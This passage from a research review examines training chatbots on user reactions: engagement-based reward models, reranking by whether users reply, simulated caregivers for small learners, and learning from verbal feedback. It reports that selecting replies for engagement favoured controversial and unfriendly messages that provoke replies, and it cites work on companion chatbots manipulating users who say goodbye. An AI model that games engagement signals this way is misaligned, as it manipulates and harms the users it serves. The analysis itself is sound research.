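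Users in the continuation group still came back more often than users with no reward model. Long conversations do not seem to drive people away, since the combined target lengthened them by 16.8% and had the best retention. More likely, a label based on continuation picks up several reasons for writing another message, only some of which also make a person open the app again the next week.

Fewer rejected responses can't explain the difference either, because the retry rate fell slightly more with the continuation model than with the model trained on retries. The continuation model therefore did best on both measures Chai could take within a session, and a company that relied on them would have chosen the target with the worst retention.

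Irvine and colleagues did not test what caused the gap, but the way responses are labeled may explain it. With K = 1, every response except the last in a conversation counts as engaging, even if it was dull. The last counts as a failure, whether it was boring, it was a good reply to someone going to bed, or the user simply had to leave. A retry is a more specific signal, because the user rejects one response but still wants an answer to the same message. In that respect it resembles the comparisons that paid annotators make.

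Averaging by session may matter too. Someone who sends 60 messages in one evening and then deletes the app raises the average conversation length, while someone who sends ten messages every evening for a month, the kind of user Chai wants to keep, may lower it.

### What the selected replies were like

Irvine and colleagues reported how long people talked but not how the chatbot's replies changed. Pang and colleagues studied the replies, using 3.1 million bot utterances and as many human ones from BlenderBot conversations between August 2022 and January 2023. They trained a separate classifier on each of several labels and used each one to choose among 20 candidate replies.

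They compared eight systems. One was unmodified BlenderBot, and another chose the candidate reply with the highest probability under the language model. The other six used the labels in the table below, all taken from the user's next message. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one from the system being tested and one from the baseline. The win rate is the percentage of pairs in which the new reply won minus the percentage in which the baseline won.

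| How the system chose a reply | Win rate against baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no reranking | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable candidate | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
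| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing chatbot messages by the "replied" signal brought no gain in human preference and came with more controversial and more unfriendly messages. Choosing them by the joy signal raised preference by 9.5 points and halved the share of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" system may have picked controversial messages "to provoke the user into responding one more time". They suggest it may have picked unfriendly ones because users who feel attacked find it hard not to answer.

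The scores also suggest a simpler problem, which is that the "replied" classifier barely distinguished between candidates. It gave the baseline's replies an average of 0.957 and the selected ones 0.999, so it predicted that nearly any reply would get an answer. When twenty candidates all score close to 1, small quirks of the classifier can decide which one is selected. The joy classifier's scores left more room to distinguish between candidates, averaging 0.486 for the baseline and 0.766 for the selected replies. Both classifiers were roughly 67% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes.

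Pang and colleagues also tried to predict whether a user would send at least a given number of further messages, but they dropped the idea after reaching at most 58.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Chai got better results with K = 2 than with K = 1, but it had many times more conversations to learn from.

### How far to trust the BlenderBot result

The preference result for "replied" is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers began with 100 comparisons per system and added another 100 only for the signals that were doing well, which did not include "replied". With 32 wins, 33 losses and 35 ties, the standard error of the win rate is about 8 points, so the true figure could easily be a moderate gain or loss.

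The increase in controversial replies is also less certain than the drop under the joy signal. Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so "replied" produced 49 controversial replies and the baseline produced 34. If we treat the two sets as independent, that difference is about 1.9 standard errors, and the rise in unfriendly replies is about 1.1. The fall from 34 controversial replies to 17 under the joy signal is about 2.6. The three signals that accounted for tone all reduced both kinds of reply, so the fall is less likely to be due to chance.

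The researchers had GPT-3.5 label these behaviours, giving it eight worked examples for each property. Its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. An error rate of up to 10% could still mean 20 wrong labels in 200, more than the 15 replies that separate "replied" from the baseline. Errors that affect both systems equally would tend to shrink a difference, but errors could create one if GPT-3.5 misjudged a type of reply that one system used more often. The "replied" system did ask for information much more often than the baseline (47.5% of replies against 32.5%). For the preference comparisons, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers only 64.5% of the time, so they hired crowdworkers.

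The crowdworkers' instructions described a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which puts provocative replies at a disadvantage. The crowdworkers were also reading other people's conversations, so their votes don't measure whether the person in the conversation would have enjoyed the reply. Pang and colleagues also mention a drawback of treating controversy as a fault: a chatbot that avoids it may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice.

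Nobody talked to the reranked BlenderBot systems, so the study can't show that choosing responses by "replied" would have lengthened conversations. Chai's experiment has the opposite gap, because it measured users' behaviour but not the content. Provocation could explain both sets of results, but testing that would take a single experiment that measured both behaviour and content.

### Where the practice stands now

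On its page *Strategic Round II*, Chai Research dates the launch of its best-of-4 reward model to March 2023 and credits it with a huge boost in day-30 retention. A year later, in *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) still used the reward model to select replies from three small models, which took turns at random within a conversation. They reported that users spent more time with this mixture than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and came back to it more. Lu and colleagues call this higher quality. But the reward model selected the small models' replies for engagement, and they describe no such selection for GPT-3.5, so a test that measures engagement favours the mixture.

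Meta has also tried to make its chatbots engaging, but has been more cautious about using users' replies as a training label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's classifiers predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, its scores correlated highly with those of a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and the two ranked successive versions of the chatbot similarly. This is some of the best evidence that whether users keep talking can correlate with how good the replies are judged to be, although the annotators were judging how engaging the replies were.

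Even so, Nie and colleagues decided that models of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Most of the problems they list come from thumbs-up reactions, but one applies equally to continuation. The classifiers relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response. A cheerful user will probably write again even after a mediocre reply. The researchers now use the continuation score only as an extra criterion when choosing sampled replies for the fine-tuning data, and trained annotators' preferences supply the main reward.

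Whether a user replies has become a minor part of Meta's training signal, but the company still judges each new version by engagement. In week-long tests on live users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous model, by up to 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbot and up to 19.4% in how much its active users did with it.

Others train directly on reactions with reinforcement learning. In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on Reddit conversations to predict how effective a reply would be in context, then used it to fine-tune language models with PPO. The models became funnier and more engaging. Their toxicity and bias also shifted in line with the training signal, which fits the concern that a model can learn whatever gets a response in the community that supplies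 the data.

Since retention separated Chai's three targets so well, an obvious idea is to train on it, but this is hard because a user's return next week depends on hundreds of messages and much else. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions instead, warn in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that such long-term signals can be much more difficult to model. Asking users may be more practical. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a survey measure predicted next-day retention on a social media feed significantly better than engagement signals did. A feed is not a conversation, but this result, like Chai's, suggests that what people do in the moment is an imperfect guide to whether they will come back.

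Some critics would also object to using retention. *Position* (2026) argues that narrow optimisation for short-term approval can steer a model against users' long-term interests, and a person may return every day to a chatbot that is bad for them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines the manipulative messages that a companion chatbot can send when a user tries to say goodbye. Its experiment was designed to separate enjoyment from other reasons for staying, such as curiosity, guilt and anger. An angry user might write several more messages to complain or to correct the chatbot, and under the K = 1 label the message that provoked the anger would count as engaging.

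## The case for a partner that answers the model itself

Some researchers think a reward model trained on recorded conversations is a poor substitute for a partner who responds to what the learner just said. A child who hears "what?" can try again and get a response to the second attempt. A frozen reward model only returns a score, which ends the exchange.

People can't play this partner for a whole training run, as Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) also point out in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*. Researchers therefore use a second, more capable language model as the caregiver or listener.

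A simulated partner can respond to any string the learner produces, however unlike child speech, and then continue the conversation. It also accounts for context, so "on the table" can count as a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. But a reward model can account for context without a partner. Chai's takes the preceding conversation as input, and a caregiver reward model could do the same.

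The drawback is that the reactions are no longer human. A simulated "what?" can't show whether real caregivers' replies carry information about grammar, because the simulated reply depends on what a large model learned from an enormous amount of text. A learner that improves may simply be absorbing the larger model's knowledge. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, acknowledge that their design could count as knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a bigger one.

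### How human the simulated reactions are

Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 play caregivers and compared their replies with those of caregivers in 40 real conversations. In one test the models answered a real child's utterance, and in another two copies of a model talked to each other as parent and child. With three example exchanges in the prompt, the models' words and sentence lengths were fairly close to those of real caregivers. But the models stayed closer to what the child had just said than real caregivers do, and their replies varied less. Both differences were statistically significant for both models in every setup. The conversations between two copies also differed more from human ones than the single answers did.

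Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better with the same prompts. Training on real transcripts seems to help a lot. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared real conversations with ones GPT-4 had written for an earlier dataset. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on about 5% of the training examples they built from CHILDES, and used it to write 250 new conversations.

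| Conversations | Fragments | Sentences with two or more predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Real, children up to 3 | 46.0% | 8.9% |
| Real, children over 3 | 39.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4, child aged 2 | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, child aged 5 | 5.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 39.4% | 8.6% |

The shortage of fragments matters because real parents ask for clarification with fragments such as "Hm?" and "what?". A simulated parent who speaks in complete sentences may rarely do this, but Bunzeck and Padovani did not count clarification requests. The Qwen result, which they describe as preliminary, shows that the mix of sentence types is right, but not that the replies make sense or suit the child's age.

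### A parent who talks and a teacher who scores

Xu, Ralston and colleagues built the most conversational of these designs in *Wanting to be Understood*. The learner is a two-layer GPT-2 with 2.9 million parameters, pretrained on about 725,000 words that parents said to infants in their first year. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the parent. Each conversation lasts 25 turns and starts from one of about 200 play scenarios, such as exploring a bin of fabric squares and plastic spoons.

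After each of the learner's utterances, Xu and colleagues prompt Gemini twice. One prompt is for the parent's next line. In the other, Gemini plays a teacher observing the conversation and rates how intelligible the child's last utterance was, from 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues chose the teacher's role to avoid inflated scores and instructed Gemini to mark down repetition. PPO updates the learner after every five utterances, and the conversation continues with the updated model.

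The simulated parent's lines give the learner something to respond to, but the reward comes from an onlooker's rating, so a "what?" from the parent has no direct effect on training. In this respect, the method is closer to standard RLHF with a machine annotator than to learning from replies.

Intelligibility rose by about 0.003 points per training epoch, or roughly 12 points over 4,000 epochs. Scores varied a lot from one epoch to the next, and the upward trend accounts for only 10% of the variation. A bigger problem is that Gemini's score was both the reward and the measure of success, so the rise is evidence that PPO worked, but not that people would find the learner easier to understand. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score 125 of the utterances. Its scores correlated moderately with Gemini's (0.57), but both are language models, and the researchers call for a check against human judgments.

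On syntax and meaning, the tests showed no consistent gain:

| Test | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the model's word groupings and parts of speech | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correct endings on made-up words ("two wugs") | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Match between word groupings and categories of meaning | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Picking the odd word out of three | 51.0% | 52.0% |

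None of these changes is distinguishable from noise. The last one amounts to about one more correct answer in a hundred.

Interaction may still be able to teach grammar. Under the scoring instructions, an utterance could be intelligible without being well-formed, so the reward did little to encourage grammatical output. The learner had also been trained on fewer than a million words, and in the experiments of Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, the effects of feedback became consistent at a million. Finally, the caregiver-trained reward model had improved the grammar of what its learner produced, but Xu and colleagues did not measure the grammar of their learner's output.

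Xu and colleagues compared the learner's utterances with those of real 20-month-olds and found that the two became more alike, both when the learner talked to Gemini and when it answered real parents. They suggest that a speaker with little knowledge is easiest to understand when it keeps things simple, as young children do. The trend was steady but very small. Over 4,000 epochs, the similarity of the learner's conversation with Gemini to child speech rose by about 0.05 on one measure and 0.005 on another. There was also no comparison run with a different reward, so we can't tell whether pressure to be understood caused the change or whether any reward that favoured short, common phrases would have done the same.

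### A listener that has to use the message

Stöpler and colleagues test whether a listener can use a message, rather than relying on an opinion about whether it is intelligible. A speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary. A listener model then answers a question about the passage, seeing only the question and the summary. The reward is the overlap between that answer and the correct one, measured by ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a perfect match. PPO updates the speaker, while the listener stays frozen so that the two can't develop a code that only they understand.

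A speaker could succeed at this game by copying out the whole passage. Stöpler and colleagues therefore subtract a cost for length:

score = (1 − λ) · ROUGE − λ · (length of summary / length of passage)

The setting λ controls how much brevity counts. For example, one summary might be half as long as the passage and earn a ROUGE of 0.6, while another is one tenth as long and earns 0.3. With λ = 0.1 they score 0.49 and 0.26, so the longer summary wins. With λ = 0.5 they score 0.05 and 0.10, so the shorter one wins even though the listener answers worse with it.

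In a second version, the penalty depends on the summary's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the listener model. A summary that keeps only content words is short but improbable, so this version should reward it less.

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether the listener's answers depended on grammar. The answers got steadily worse as they scrambled more of the words in a passage, but scrambling also changes who did what to whom, so that result mixes grammar with meaning. Removing all the function words, such as "the" and "of", is a cleaner test of grammar, and it made the answers only slightly worse. Because the listener can fill in these missing words so well, it gives the speaker little incentive to include them.

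Training from scratch failed. The speaker first learned next-word prediction from 70 million tokens of web text, then alternated between this training and the game, with no penalty for length. In four runs the reward never rose, and the models soon produced nonsense.

The researchers then started from T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, and trained it for 240 steps at each of five values of λ. With no penalty, the listener's answers improved, but the summaries grew from about 50% to over 70% of the passage's length. With a length penalty of λ = 0.5 or more, the answers became worse than at the start, and the summaries had many content words and few function words. The summary of one passage about the Apollo landing sites was "(31 mi) above the Moon." With the surprisal penalty, the language stayed much closer to the original model's, and the answers got worse only at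 λ = 0.9 or more.

No setting improved grammar, measured either by errors in the summaries or by performance on BLiMP. BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and the model should assign a higher probability to the correct one. T5-small scored close to chance on BLiMP before fine-tuning, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small change.

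The samples also show how little the listener's reward measured. One unpenalised summary gave the wrong year for NASA's lunar orbiter and made nearly the same statement about it three times, yet it received a reward of 0.60. The listener only had to find the answer to one question. Stöpler and colleagues cite earlier work in which speakers learned to exploit statistical quirks of a frozen listener, a weakness that frozen reward models share.

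### Simulated answers against recorded ones

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, come closest to comparing human and simulated data directly. Their learner is a 135-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words of CHILDES dialogue, with the speaker labels left in. It gets a caregiver's utterance and has to answer as the child. A teacher model, Llama-3.2-3B, answers the same utterance as a child would, and four versions of PPO use four rewards:

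- the share of words that the learner's answer has in common with the teacher's;
- the similarity in meaning between the two answers;
- a score from 0 to 5 for fit and fluency, given by another model, OLMo-2-7B;
- how probable the teacher finds the learner's answer, compared with ten answers of its own.

For the last reward, an answer that beats eight of the ten gets 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

The researchers compared PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers and needs no separate reward model. DPO follows from the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives β · log(π/ρ) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to one prompt. The constant cancels in the pairwise loss of standard RLHF, which leaves

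loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x) ) )

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the other. Before training, π and ρ are identical and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, if training has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂, the loss is 0.626. The policy never generates an answer during training, so nobody reacts to anything it says.

In the natural pairs, the preferred answer is what a child in the archive said next, and the dispreferred answer is a random child utterance with the same number of words. For example, after "pull the string", the real answer was "and where do they hook it?" and the random one was "do you know what it was?". In the synthetic pairs, Llama's answer replaces the child's. The main test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the real answer than to the random one, using about 8,000 held-out natural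 pairs. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP, restricted to words that occur in CHILDES.

| Model | Dialogue pairs, same number of words | Dialogue pairs, same number of tokens | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| DPO, natural pairs | 68.4 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| DPO, synthetic pairs | 64.9 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| PPO, shared words | 62.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| PPO, similar meaning | 61.1 | 63.6 | 64.7 |
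| PPO, OLMo's score | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| PPO, teacher's probability | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

With 8,000 pairs, the sampling error is about half a point, so the gain from natural DPO and most of the losses from PPO are real for this model. Other training runs might come out differently, because the researchers did not search extensively for good settings and call the work a pilot.

The test favors natural DPO over the PPO versions, because natural DPO was trained on the same task, preferring a real answer to a random one, and the PPO versions were trained for other objectives. Comparing the two DPO models is a better way to judge human against simulated data, because the method is the same. Training on natural answers raised the score by 4.1 points, and training on Llama's raised it by 0.6.

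Some of Llama's answers show why. When a mother asked "can you say that?", the real child said "okay the hungry hungry caterpillar", while Llama wrote "yes, mother can say that." Asked to respond to "I think they're all friends together, aren't they?", Llama repeated the sentence word for word in three of ten attempts, despite an instruction not to repeat the mother's words. The synthetic pairs also have a flaw that may matter as much as the quality of Llama's answers. Every preferred answer comes from Llama and every dispreferred one from a real child, and their lengths don't match, so the learner can separate them by style without learning what fits the question. This would explain why the synthetic pairs were easier to tell apart in training but helped so little on the test.

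Padovani and colleagues suspect that their PPO rewards were too indirect, and that a single reference answer can mislead the learner. Two children in their data answered "what is it?" with "a baby caterpillar!" and "I don't know!". Both answers are fine, but a learner that gives one when the reference is the other earns almost no reward for shared words. Training was also unstable. OLMo's score rose by about half a point and then fell from around step 3,000, so the researchers evaluated an early version of that model.

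These results favour recorded human speech over simulated speech, but the recordings are of children's answers. Padovani and colleagues did not train on caregivers' reactions, recorded or simulated, so their experiment does not show which kind of reaction makes the better reward.

### Partners that also demonstrate

Ma and colleagues got much better results when training from scratch by having the partner provide example completions for the learner. A student model and a trained teacher model complete the same five-token opening, and both completions go into the PPO batch. The reward compares how advanced a text looks with how long the student has been training, so the same sentence gets a higher reward early in training than later. One PPO step follows every three steps of ordinary next-word prediction.

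One measure is the training step by which the model has made half of its eventual progress in predicting a word. For common words in one of the two text collections, this took about 870 steps with ordinary training, 790 when the model also got rewards for its own attempts, 400 with demonstrations alone, and 130 with both. Rewards therefore helped little on their own but much more alongside demonstrations. The models learned words faster, but their vocabularies ended up about the same size as with ordinary training.

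The ordinary training steps may also have kept the student stable. In *BAMBINO-LM*, Shen, Joshi and Chen (2024) rewarded an English model for producing Italian to which an Italian "parent" model assigned high probability. They report that the English model tended to repeat words unless they alternated PPO with ordinary training. Alternation was not enough for Stöpler and colleagues, whose listener never gave the student examples to imitate.

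With enough pretraining, a bare score can be an efficient reward. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to rate a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. After interactive training on 1 million words of input, a model pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million without interaction. Its score was still only 2.3 out of 9, and the teacher model again provided both the reward and the evaluation score. Grammar scores barely changed, and a model with 20 million words of pretraining mostly learned to write longer stories, which also earned higher rewards.

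Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, combined preference training with a partner that responds to the learner's own words. The learner model continues a telephone conversation, a teacher model rewrites its reply, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer. Human raters judged most of the resulting dialogues grammatical and cohesive, but none appropriate or coherent. They judged the teacher's side of the conversations the same way, which suggests that a simulated partner may struggle to hold a sensible conversation with a learner this weak.

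### How to choose between recorded and simulated reactions

Researchers could test a simulated caregiver without any fine-tuning by giving it the children's utterances from the archive, with the conversation before each one, and running its replies through the classifier that labels real caregivers' replies. Its clarification requests should follow ungrammatical utterances slightly more often than grammatical ones, as real caregivers' requests do. If the gap were much wider, the learner would get clearer feedback on grammar than children do. If there were no gap, the requests would give the learner no signal about grammar. Liu and Fourtassi already collected replies of this kind, but they compared length, vocabulary and alignment, not clarification requests.

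That test favours a reward model trained on the archive, which should do best there. The argument for a live partner is about new sentences, so testing it requires new human reactions. One could fine-tune three copies of the same starting model, one against a recorded reward model with context, one against a prompted caregiver, and one against a caregiver model fine-tuned on transcripts. Parents would then respond to a sample of what each copy says. This is feasible because they would only check the predictions on a few thousand sentences, not supply every reward.

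If the recorded model with context predicted parents' responses as well as the simulated caregivers did, the remaining argument for a partner would be that it lets the learner try again. Stöpler and colleagues and Padovani and colleagues end the exchange after one message. Xu and colleagues let it continue but score each utterance separately. The transcripts from Xu and colleagues could show whether the learner speaks more clearly after the simulated parent asks "what?" than before, which is how Nikolaus and colleagues measured the effect of clarification requests on real children.

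## The case for learning from what the reply says

If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence and the user writes "I said YES or NO only", the reply shows what the chatbot did wrong. The rewards described so far would turn that reply into a single number for PPO to maximise, and the answer would count as a success under the "replied" label. Some researchers want to train on the words of the reply instead.

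Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both be converted to a score of 0.8, although they call for different changes. A comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. Scores also tend to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, which biases a model trained on both.

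One method teaches a model to reproduce each answer given the comment it received. At test time, the prompt includes a favourable comment, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn it. GPT-5-nano supplied both comments and scores, so the researchers could compare the two. Training on comments reached 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, and training on scores with GRPO reached 38.4%. The comments worked as well as the scores, but their extra information brought no visible gain. Maths may be an unfavourable test for comments, because answers are mostly right or wrong, which a score can record.

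Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured the loss more directly. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting a crucial condition from a database command, and asked two models to improve the altered answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| Feedback given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
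|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

When told only that something was wrong, each model improved roughly a third as much as it did with full instructions, so most of the benefit came from what the instructions said. However, this experiment tested revision within a conversation, and a training method has to make the improvement last after the feedback is gone.

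### Scoring each word in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own ability to understand a complaint. After the model answers a message and the user replies, the researchers give the same model the original conversation again, with the reply added as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The model then calculates how probable each token of its old answer is given the reply, without writing a new answer.

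The training signal for token i is the change in log probability:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation, y the original answer, y₍<ᵢ₎ the part of y before token i, and o the user's reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. The method needs no reward model, and each token gets its own signal.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?" and complains when the model answers "YES, water is wet." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

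| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, where the answer stopped following the instruction. Once the model has written "YES, water", the words "is wet" are likely with or without the complaint, so they get almost no blame. A single low score for the whole answer would also have penalized "YES", which the user wanted.

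This calculation covers only the tokens that the model wrote. It estimates a fuller update that minimises the KL divergence between the model's distributions with and without the reply, over the whole vocabulary at every position. The fuller update would also directly raise the probability of ending the answer after "YES". In the sampled version, the EOS token becomes more likely when the comma becomes less likely, or when the model stops there in another sample.

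Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model updates by Bayes' rule, treating the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. This assumption fits complaints poorly. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely to follow a full sentence than a plain "YES", so a model that strictly applied Bayes' rule would give the full sentence a higher probability after reading the complaint. The method can still get the right sign because the prompt tells the model to use the reply as guidance, so it depends on the model following instructions.

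The signal can also be less specific than the example suggests. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) shows a response where the signal was nearly uniform, rewarding generic tokens about as much as problem-specific ones.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat logs selected for signs of user feedback. The conversations gave about 50,000 examples, each pairing an answer with the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval is a win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The ArenaHard column covers difficult maths and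 coding prompts, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unselected WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
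| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval and IFEval scores rose for all four models, but most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points amounts to about six more prompts. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval is much harder to attribute to chance, although the same model got worse at maths and coding.

Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from imitating them. Unrelated replies seem to do little harm. In one example, a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", and the signal was close to zero for every token of the email. This helps explain why training on unselected conversations still worked fairly well.

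The method adapted quickly to individual preferences. For a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, so this shows that the model learned the preferences Qwen3-8B simulated. Real users are less consistent, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a benign correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

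Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different group, got less favourable results in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They used the method as a baseline on MemoryBench, where a language model simulates the feedback. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for Ministral3-14B. Both models lost almost five points on tasks with long inputs and long outputs. Li and colleagues were testing their own competing method, but the losses are several times larger than the variation between runs.

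### Giving credit to the right turn

An agent that handles a customer's problem over twenty messages may make one mistake in the middle. Training usually rewards the final result, so if the conversation succeeds, the mistake gets the same credit as every other step. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses each customer reaction to adjust the credit for the agent's previous turn, including any software tools it used.

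A language model plays the customer and labels what the customer is doing in each message. The agent never sees these labels. Confirming a proposal, giving requested information or closing the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counts as −1, and vague replies count as 0. This scoring also loses much of the reply's content, but each score applies to one turn instead of the whole conversation.

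For each task, the agent makes eight attempts. The researchers standardise the final results across the attempts by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They do the same for the reactions to each numbered turn, and then add the two:

credit for a turn = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. Every turn in a successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of 1.73, and every turn in a failed one gets −0.58. On the third turn, six customers react well (+0.58 after standardising) and two challenge the agent (−1.73). If a customer challenged the agent in a successful attempt, the credit for that turn drops by half, to 0.87. If a customer reacted well in a failed attempt, the blame is also halved, to −0.29. The verified outcome still determines whether training encourages or discourages what the agent did.

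When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the outcome advantage is zero, so the agent can learn only from the reactions. This happened in 39% of task groups with the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% with the 14-billion-parameter model.

Learning from what the reply says raised the average success rate across nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one, compared with training on outcomes alone. It did better in all three pairs of training runs at each size. For the larger model, about 97% of the total improvement came from the two telecom sets, where success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. The other seven sets gained about 0.4 points on average.

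Some results got worse. The smaller model fell from 52.2% to 43.8% on one retail set, and the larger model lost 1.8 and 6.7 points on two retail sets. On a separate benchmark of collaborative tasks, both models delivered slightly fewer travel plans.

Telecom customers carry out steps on their own phones and say what happened. In one conversation, the agent explains how to check the network setting and the customer reports that it is "2G only". The reply shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. A retail customer often can't see whether the agent has changed an order correctly, so a friendly reply is weaker evidence that the change was correct.

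Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the timing of the reactions mattered. They trained the smaller model once under each of these conditions:

| How reactions affected credit | All nine sets | Two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the turn just before | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Not used | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random sign | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed sign | 15.1% | 17.1% |

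Shifting the reactions by one turn removed the whole gain, so the benefit can't come just from giving different turns different credit. The 5.5-point gap between correct and shifted timing is also much larger than the differences between repeated runs, which were under two points. However, a deployed version would have to infer the label from the message, because real customers don't state their intentions as the simulator does. Zhao and colleagues have not tested this.

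Local credit and verbal learning can work together. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on users' corrections and repeated requests. It turns signs of how well an action went into scalar rewards and uses hindsight training for replies that say what to do differently, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026).

### When the content of feedback made models worse

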